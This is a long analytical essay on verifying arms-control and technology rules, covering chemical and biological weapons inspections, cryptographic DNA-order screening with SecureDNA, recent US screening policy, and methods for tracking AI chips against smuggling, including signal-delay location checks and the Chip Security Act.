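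The theory explains less well who supported the protocol. Britain and the United States faced the same technology in 2001, and both had large drug companies and biodefence laboratories to protect, yet Britain was willing to go ahead. The dispute over export controls also had little to do with the difficulty of telling a weapon from a vaccine. Some developing countries wanted easier access to equipment and materials, while exporters wanted to keep the right to refuse. An article in War on the Rocks lists commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls among the political reasons for the protocol's failure.

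However, some of this politics stems from the technology. Drug companies opposed inspections partly because a visitor could learn so much from their plants. Most plausibly, technology ruled out verification that was both cheap and convincing, and politics then determined whether governments would accept verification that was expensive and partial.

### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the obvious test of the theory, because the chemical industry is also enormous and full of trade secrets. The convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

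| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 193 | 189 |
| Permanent staff | about 500 | about four |
| Declarations | Compulsory | Voluntary in practice |
| Routine inspections of industry | 241 a year before the pandemic | None |
| If one member accuses another | Inspection at 12 hours' notice | Complaint to the Security Council |

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, many of them weapon ingredients. Schedule 3 covers weapon ingredients and older poisons that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Companies must report production of these chemicals above certain quantities. They must also declare plants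 that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since a government could convert some of these plants to make weapons.

In a routine inspection, a small team tours the plant, reads its records and checks that the equipment matches the declaration. A Schedule 2 site gets 48 hours' notice and a Schedule 3 site gets 120. The team may take samples, and its instruments can run software that recognises only chemicals relevant to the convention and hides everything else, a working example of structured transparency. At 241 visits a year, the OPCW would take about twenty years to visit each of the nearly 5,000 sites open to inspection once, but it visits the riskier ones much more often.

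A challenge inspection is for cases where one member accuses another of cheating. The accused country gets 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive and cannot refuse them. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority. The host must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival, and the two sides then negotiate managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random. If it blocks access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not breaking the treaty.

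No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection of another member. After the 2018 poisoning of a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to confirm the identity of the nerve agent but did not demand to inspect Russian laboratories. Much of the reluctance is probably because an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and might clear a guilty government.

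The OPCW verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes of agent, by July 2023. It has been less effective against governments that lie. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. In November 2026, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* repeated the British government's accusation that Russia had used nerve agents for assassinations, and said that Russian forces were using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Russia denies breaking the treaty. Routine visits to chemical plants would be unlikely to detect a few grams of poison in a state laboratory.

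This record partly supports Vaynman and Volpe. Industrial integration did not prevent chemical inspections, plausibly because weapons work is easier to distinguish from civilian work with chemicals than with germs. A chemical arsenal requires tonnes of particular ingredients, which do not multiply as germs do, so inspectors can check purchases against output. But this explanation may be circular if we call chemicals distinguishable only because we know the treaty worked. The politics also differed, since American chemical manufacturers helped design the inspections and lobbied for the treaty, while drug companies fought routine visits under the biological protocol.

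### Trump's AI verification system

In 2021 the United States proposed a new working group on the Biological Weapons Convention that could consider measures to "enhance assurance of compliance", CBW Events reported. At a conference in December 2022, the treaty's members agreed to set one up. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the conference, later called this the end of a 21-year deadlock, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had 60 days, spread over four years, to discuss seven subjects, including verification.

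On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel. Fluegel saw a political opening in the speech, though no expert expected AI to solve verification on its own.

The administration published no plan. Its main follow-up was a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The first question on the flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an article on a disarmament blog, the American under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, suggested in his speech that AI could help countries fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of DNA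 orders. He mentioned effective verification measures only at the end, without connecting them to AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea to that month's negotiations.

There has been little sign of progress since. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports on the August talks, records American objections to wording about "legally-binding" verification but no American proposal for an AI system. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, says that the White House biosecurity team had shrunk from about 30 people under President Biden to a handful, and that at times nobody worked on the subject full-time.

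AI could still help search publications, purchases and satellite images for inconsistencies, though Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends treating it as a support tool and never as an automated judge of compliance. Secret weapons laboratories are rare, so most of its alarms would probably be false, as with Bostrom's freedom tags, and someone would have to visit the flagged laboratories to check. The convention has nobody to do this, so for now an AI system would mostly produce unverified accusations.

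### The talks in December 2026

The working group was supposed to finish in December 2025 but failed to agree on a report, and Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that followed, according to The Trench. The group continued into 2026. Every decision requires consensus, so in practice each member has a veto. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that in February members still disagreed about whether all verification measures had to be legally binding or whether voluntary ones could also help.

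By the end of August negotiators had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the agreed parts bind nobody unless the whole report passes, and the remainder includes some of the hardest questions. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The old argument over exports also continues, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as deeply contested.

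The draft would create a scientific advisory body and a fund to help poorer countries, but it would not provide for inspectors. It proposes another working group, open to all members, to develop possible verification measures. According to a United Nations transcript, a compromise text from August would have that group discuss prohibited activities, types and quantities of agents, equipment, and means of delivery. So even if the talks succeed, members will be taking up many of the questions that the VEREX experts studied in 1992.

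The last five days of negotiation are scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a full review of the convention in 2027. Bencini warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to talk privately about moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Investigators could then look into a suspected attack, but the protocol does not prohibit countries from developing or stockpiling the weapons.

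## Screening DNA orders without reading them

Companies that make DNA to order already do some of the checking that the Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for. A researcher who needs a gene usually sends a supplier its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four bases of DNA. Before building the molecule and posting it, the supplier can check whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous virus or toxin, and whether the customer has a good reason to want it.

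IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy paper from an American think tank, explains why DNA orders are a useful thing to check. The genome sequences of viruses are usually free online, but the physical DNA still has to be obtained. In 1992 members of Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain samples of Ebola and failed. A similar group today could try to order DNA instead, although using it would take a good deal of laboratory skill. Checking orders also affects far fewer people than Bostrom's freedom tags would, since most people never buy DNA.

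This kind of check puts two secrets at risk. One is the customer's design, which may be an unpatented drug or an enzyme that took years to develop. The other is the list of dangerous sequences, which could show an attacker what to look for. SecureDNA, a free screening system, was designed to protect both.

The supplier has to read the order to make the DNA, so SecureDNA hides the order only from the outside organisations that help to screen it. A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so nobody outside the laboratory needs to see the sequence.

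### How SecureDNA compares sequences

An international group of biologists and cryptographers built SecureDNA, and a foundation launched it in late 2022, according to *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025). The system is an example of structured transparency because it is meant to show the supplier only whether an order contains a listed hazard.

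A simpler design would run each sequence through a hash function, a fixed public procedure that turns any input into a random-looking number. The supplier could then compare the hashes of its order with a list of hashed hazards. But anyone who got hold of the list could hash every known virus and see which ones were on it. SecureDNA prevents this by adding a secret key, *k*, that no single organisation holds.

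The check has five steps:

1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping windows. SecureDNA can screen orders as short as 30 bases. With 30-base windows, an order of 1,000 bases has 1,000 − 30 + 1 = 971 of them.
2. The software hashes each window *s* to get *H*(*s*), picks a random number *r*, and calculates *H*(*s*)<sup>*r*</sup>. This is called blinding, because the result gives away nothing about *s*.
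3. The software sends the blinded window to several key-holders, each with a share of *k*. Their combined replies amount to *H*(*s*)<sup>*rk*</sup>.
4. The software removes *r*, which leaves *H*(*s*)<sup>*k*</sup>.
5. It sends this number to the hazard database, which stores *H*(*h*)<sup>*k*</sup> for every window *h* on the list. If the number is in the database, the order contains a listed window.

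In short,

$$H(s)\;\rightarrow\;H(s)^{r}\;\rightarrow\;H(s)^{rk}\;\rightarrow\;H(s)^{k}$$

The method uses a number system in which it is easy to raise a number to a power but practically impossible to work out which power someone used. In a small example, far too small to be secure, we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23, and let *H*(*s*) = 3, *r* = 4 and *k* = 5. The supplier calculates 3<sup>4</sup> = 81, which leaves 12, and sends 12. Raising 12 to the power 5 leaves 18. Powers repeat every 11 steps here, so the supplier can undo the 4 by raising 18 to the power 3, because 4 × 3 = 12 is one more than 11. This leaves 13, the same as 3<sup>5</sup>, so the supplier has obtained *H*(*s*)<sup>*k*</sup> without learning *k*.

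No key-holder has to know *k* either. Three of them could hold the shares 2, 6 and 8, which add up to 16, or 5 after subtracting 11. Each would raise 12 to the power of its own share and return the remainder after dividing by 23, giving 6, 9 and 8. Multiplying these replies gives 432, which leaves a remainder of 18, the same number as before. In this version all three have to take part. Other ways of splitting a key require only some of the key-holders, such as any three of five, so that screening continues when a server fails.

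### Who learns what, and what happens if key-holders collude

| Party | What it receives | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The order and the result | The sequence, which it needs anyway, and whether it matches the list |
| Each key-holder | Blinded windows | Roughly how long the order is and when it arrived |
| Hazard database | Windows transformed with *k* | Whether any window matches, and whether two orders share a fragment |

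However fast their computers, the key-holders cannot work out *H*(*s*) from the blinded number. In the small example, 12 could have come from any of the ten possible values of *H*(*s*), each with a different *r*, and a key-holder has no way to tell which is right. The hazard database receives less information than a person reading the order would, but the same window always produces the same number. Whoever runs the database could therefore tell that two orders have a gene in common, even if they couldn't tell which gene.

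Colluding key-holders learn nothing about *k* if there are too few of them to reconstruct it. If there are enough, they can calculate *H*(*s*)<sup>*k*</sup> for any sequence. With a copy of the hazard database, they could test which known sequences are on the list. With the database's records, they could also test guesses about the orders it has received. Guessing would work well for a familiar gene but badly for a wholly new design, since there are about a billion billion possible windows of 30 bases. Without those records, even all the key-holders together could not read the blinded windows, because *r* never leaves the supplier.

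The protection therefore depends on how separate these organisations are. If the key-holders were in different countries and had different funders, it would be harder for them to collude or for one government to pressure them all. If one company ran all the servers, the same algebra would protect very little.

A dishonest supplier could also submit many sequences to find out what is on the list. Query limits make this harder, but they cannot be very tight because a large supplier routinely submits millions of windows. The 2025 analysis found weaknesses in the design around the cryptography but did not break the cryptography.

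### False alarms and permits

Most suppliers use software that looks for similarities between an order and known hazards. This raises many false alarms, because harmless organisms share a lot of DNA with dangerous ones, and each alarm needs expensive human review, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. Jason Gammack, the head of a company that makes DNA, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier usually looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. He adds that screening is costly, delays some orders, and occasionally means turning away a sale.

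SecureDNA looks for exact matches instead. Its developers leave out any window that also appears in an unrelated sequence in public databases, so a match is strong evidence that the order contains part of a listed hazard. Exact matching would miss altered versions of a hazard, so the list also includes variants that the developers predict would still work. They choose some of these variants at random so that an attacker cannot know which changes the list covers.

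Fewer false alarms make screening less intrusive as well as cheaper. If a supplier received 67,000 orders and its software wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, staff would have to question 670 innocent customers. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, they would have to question about seven.

A vaccine laboratory that orders DNA from a virus on the list will set off the alarm even with better matching, because the match is correct. Without exemptions, the researchers with the best reasons to study dangerous viruses would face the longest delays. SecureDNA's exemptions are digitally signed permits that specify which listed sequences a laboratory may order. The system checks the permit along with the order and lets the permitted matches through.

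A permit system also relies on the people who sign and hold the permits being trustworthy. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. He had legitimate access to anthrax, and a scientist in his position today could probably get a permit. The system can still keep a record of what such a person ordered, which might deter them or help investigators after an attack.

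### Published tests

SecureDNA's developers have run it on 67 million base pairs of DNA that suppliers had made for customers. The 2025 analysis describes the system as working in near real time. Speed matters because a supplier that takes days to screen an order may lose it to one that doesn't screen.

The developers also tested how well their method resists deliberate disguise. They used it to protect nine short stretches of a virus that infects only bacteria, and asked a red team, a group playing the part of attackers, to try up to 21,000 altered versions of each. The developers then measured which altered versions still worked, and estimated that a database for regulated pathogens would block 99.999 percent of attacks that used working sequences. The estimate is encouraging, but it extrapolates from one harmless virus to many dangerous ones, and it comes from the people who designed the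 system.

AI-designed sequences have exposed gaps in suppliers' screening software, and the companies that make it had shipped fixes by the time a study in *Science* described the problem in October 2025, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

### An open alternative

By contrast, IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation based in Geneva, publishes the code of its Common Mechanism for anyone to read and use. The software compares an order with known hazards and public databases to check whether its closest relatives are dangerous or harmless. A supplier can run it on its own computers, so the customer's design stays inside the company without blinding or key-holders.

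Openness makes the tool easier to trust and improve. Scientists can find mistakes in it, and a supplier in a country that distrusts the United States or Switzerland can check that it doesn't send orders abroad. It would also be hard to secretly add something unrelated to biosecurity, such as a competitor's patented gene. But an attacker can also read the code and look for blind spots in private. With a service like SecureDNA, an attacker would have to submit queries to find them, which the service can limit and might recognise as suspicious.

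Hiding the screening list's entries for well-known pathogens achieves little, because their genomes and government lists of controlled pathogens are already public. Secrecy is more useful for recently discovered threats and unpublished variants. A sensible compromise might be an open tool for the well-known hazards and a small protected list for the rest.

Supporters of open tools can still want some secrecy. Tessa Alexanian, who spent several years building the Common Mechanism, now runs the DNA security programme at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) lists "strategic ambiguity" among Sentinel's goals for 2030, meaning that an attacker should not be able to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through. This requires discretion about individual suppliers' weaknesses, but the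 code can still be published.

### Who decides what is dangerous

SecureDNA's curators have considerable power because they decide what goes on its list, and neither the key-holders nor the customers can see the entries. A government could press the curators to add genes used to make illegal drugs, and a company could lobby them to add genes covered by its patents. Secret match lists on phones raise the same worry.

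DNA screening has a safeguard that many secret lists lack, because the supplier knows the sequence it submitted. If the system flags a gene for insulin, the supplier can see that something is wrong and complain. This check covers only listed sequences that someone orders, and a supplier may not recognise an obscure gene. A stronger safeguard would be to let independent scientists inspect the whole list under strict confidentiality and require their approval for changes.

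Even honest curators will find it hard to decide which sequences to screen for, because many genes from dangerous viruses do nothing harmful by themselves, while a gene on no government list may turn out to be dangerous. American rules were due to change in October 2026 from covering sequences that resemble a listed pathogen to covering sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. On 2 October, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued guidance on how to apply the standard, though it had promised to do so before the deadline.

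A new American policy has since given the job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards. NIST will maintain both the list and the algorithm for deciding which sequences are of concern. A public agency is easier to hold to account than a private foundation, but also closer to the police and intelligence services. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, identifies another risk, regulatory capture, in which the industry comes to shape the rules in its own interest.

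### American rules up to November 2026

Screening began as a voluntary practice. After researchers made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to screen sequences and customers, keep records, and follow common guidelines for reporting worrying orders to the authorities (*Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, The Scientist). Gammack, whose company screens its orders, calls the result "largely an honor system".

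In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required recipients of federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed its screening rules, according to the US health department's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Guidance from Rutgers University gives the length of the shortest sequences that must be screened as 200 bases, falling to 50 from 13 October 2026. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

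The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 bases or more with a tool that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

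The most important change is that NIST will test suppliers and screening tools with simulated attacks, whereas the old framework relied largely on suppliers' own statements. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. However, NIST's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that the money would arrive, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

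Under the policy, verified screening tools will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a false alarm could put an innocent researcher's name in a police file instead of leading to a phone call from the supplier. If the eight-year records include sequences, suppliers will store the designs that systems like SecureDNA are built to hide. There are good reasons for both rules, since an attacker whom one supplier turns away may try another. But the rules make it important to limit who can search the records and for what purpose.

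### Private customers and other countries

The American policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both publicly and privately funded customers may find it easier to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. This makes it hard to tell how much of the market the policy reaches. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has long said that its members account for about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That is the industry's own estimate, and it is a poor guide to small suppliers, which may be more likely to skip screening. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

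Two bills in Congress would extend the rules to the rest of the American market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result soon after the next Congress begins in January 2027. Major American suppliers support such legislation. They already pay for screening, and a law would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping it. A California bill, AB 1864, has similar aims, though Gammack warns that separate state rules would be easy to avoid.

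Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 but made it voluntary for suppliers and customers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in a draft Biotech Act, which needed the approval of the European Parliament and member governments. Hopkins also mentions an initiative in New Zealand. She argues that American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to sell in America. This is plausible for large exporters, but the rules would give a supplier with no American customers no reason to change.

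Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's developers, welcomed the American policy but thought some of its key wording was too vague and wanted it to cover every customer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that researchers can modify DNA in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA. She considers screening necessary but would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

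### Benchtop synthesizers

Benchtop machines could make the supplier's checkpoint less useful, because their owners don't have to send each order to a company. The American health department already recommends that manufacturers verify their customers and build in a check for dangerous sequences before the machine makes anything, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. The November policy requires machines bought by federally funded laboratories to refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

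Private screening is particularly valuable here because a laboratory might reasonably object to sending the design of everything it makes to an outside server. SecureDNA's blinding would let the machine check each job without revealing the design. The machine would also have to resist tampering, since its owner controls the room it is in and has plenty of time to try.

The policy applies only to new machines. Gronvall worries about the many already in use, which manufacturers are encouraged but not required to buy back or exchange. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their 2030 goals, but as far as they can tell, nobody is working on the problem full-time.

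## Tracking where AI chips are

Like benchtop synthesizers, AI chips can be moved or resold by a customer without telling the maker. A government that wanted to limit AI development, alone or under a treaty, would first have to find out who holds the most advanced chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on projects that use thousands of these chips for several months. Inspectors could miss such a project if it ran in a data centre they didn't know about, even if they checked all the others.

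*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, each of which may be too small to attract attention. Chips are easier to follow because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of those. Chips also don't multiply as bacteria do. In principle, inspectors could draw up a material balance for chips, as UNSCOM tried to do for Iraq's weapons.

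American export controls are the nearest thing to an international limit today. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, though the Trump administration has allowed some sales of the H200, which is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) cites an estimate that this policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. American rules do not apply to chips that China designs and makes itself, so they cover a smaller share of the world's supply as China's chip industry grows.

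### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody has a reliable total for the AI chips smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The high end would be enough to train leading models, while the low end would be a minor problem.

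Investigators have documented much less. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, that is about 340 chips. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of purchases, or about 115,000 chips at the same price, to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected smuggling. But nobody has publicly shown how many of the purchased chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has counted every one of its chips there.

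In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A senator's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth over $100 million (Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). These figures probably overlap, so adding them would be misleading. Nvidia maintains that smuggling is negligible next to China's own chipmaking capacity, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli news report. Nvidia has an obvious interest in a low figure, and politicians who want tighter controls have an interest in a high one.

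### Registries and inspections

A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and approved location, and owners would have to report every sale or move. It would reveal how much computing power each company has, which many companies keep secret, but not how they use it. An owner could evade the registry by selling a chip and continuing to report it at the old address.

Inspectors can test the registry by visiting. Scher and Thiergart say that they could begin immediately, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They would not have to look at every chip. Suppose a data centre has secretly sold 2 percent of its chips. If inspectors pick 150 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

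$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%$$

Inspection visits work only if the owner cannot prepare for them. With a week's notice, a dishonest owner might borrow chips from another site and relabel them. Visits also require access, which a rival government may refuse.

Hidden tracking devices don't require access but are easy to defeat. Some Dell and Supermicro servers reportedly left the factory or warehouse with trackers inside, and resellers in Asia are said to remove them before sending the servers on (heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*).

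### What a signal delay proves

A chip can also help show where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the server measures the round-trip time *t*.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. With *t* in milliseconds, the distance *d* to the chip in kilometres is therefore at most

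$$d \le \frac{200 \times t}{2} = 100\,t$$

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and each millisecond the chip spends computing its signature adds 100 kilometres to that maximum.

A chip's reply to a server cannot travel faster than light, so the reply time puts an upper limit on how far away the chip is. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away. Suppose a company sells chips to a data centre in southern Malaysia and requires them to answer a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 20 milliseconds. The 10-millisecond limit would be useless for a data centre in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to answer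 a local server within about one millisecond to rule out the possibility that it is in China.

TechSpot reports that Tim Fist, a former engineer, expects the method to identify the country a chip is in. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University estimates that it can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best (Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026)). Light travels 20 miles of fibre and back in about a third of a millisecond, so this accuracy would require a server very close to the chip and almost no delay from other causes.

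A fast reply proves that something holding the chip's key was near the server at that moment. Scher and Thiergart consider the key the main security problem. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it on an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer the server while the chip worked in China. Better tamper-proofing would make the key harder to extract.

A fast reply also doesn't show who is using the chip or what it is computing. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips would still pass every location check. The US Commerce Department issued separate rules on this kind of remote access in November 2026.

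A slow reply proves less, since the chip may be in China or the network may be congested. A chip kept offline doesn't reply at all. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests pairing delay checks with a central registry so that regulators would know which chips should reply. It estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

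False alarms should be easier to manage than they would be with Bostrom's freedom tags. If one in a thousand compliant chips failed its check, a million compliant chips would produce a thousand false alarms. But large data centres hold thousands of chips each, so inspectors could resolve many alarms in one visit.

### The Chip Security Act

According to Reuters, Bill Foster, a US congressman and physicist who used to design chips, planned a bill in 2025 that would track AI chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced that May and cosponsored by Foster, deals mainly with tracking.

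The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* notes that this version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. Companies would have to report credible information about smuggling, and the Secretary of Commerce could waive some rules that might harm American competitiveness.

The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", which could be a location check or a periodic audit at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. This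 is a reasonable worry, though the department could still require surprise visits in its rules.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put that assurance in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

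The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It calls the industry's demand for global validation a catch-22, because the industry also opposes the deployment needed for that validation. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to guard its own AI chips against theft (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). A rough check therefore seems feasible for owners who cooperate, but these examples are weaker evidence that it would survive a determined attempt to steal the keys.

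The Chip Security Act gained momentum in November 2026, after Huang's relationship with an executive whose company was under investigation for export violations became public. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. According to Eastland, he was the last lawmaker whose approval this needed. Earlier that day, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted a campaigner for AI safety who put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65 percent. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but as of 4 December it had not passed this one, and the act was not yet law.

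Another bill, which the Senate passed in May, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. Whistleblowers could report chips that smugglers keep offline, which delay checks cannot find.

### What Nvidia built

In December 2025 Nvidia announced a service, later called Fleet Intelligence, that data centres could choose to install to monitor their own chips. Besides location, the service collects data on the chips' power use, temperature, memory, errors and how busy they are, as well as each server's disk and network usage, according to Nvidia (2026). A program on each server gathers this data but cannot change the server's settings.

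The service can also check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The chip signs measurements of its state, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. When Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, this check worked only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The chips C4ADS traced were all from older generations.

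It is less clear how the service establishes location. The Decoder summarises a Reuters report that Nvidia had developed a feature that times messages between a chip and the company's servers. The list of commands in Nvidia's *Usage* includes no timing test, but it does include a "compute zone" label, which the operator can set or change. Operators can also produce a signed inventory for an auditor. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, the signature proves that the service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. If the location in the file is only a label the operator entered, the signature does not prove that the location is correct.

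The service later became mandatory for some companies. By November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the service at all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the service will verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says it has not disclosed any penalties.

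This is a mild and openly announced form of function creep, in which a maintenance tool came to be used for export control within a year. Customers may have little choice about adopting it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, who said his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

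### Backdoors and kill switches

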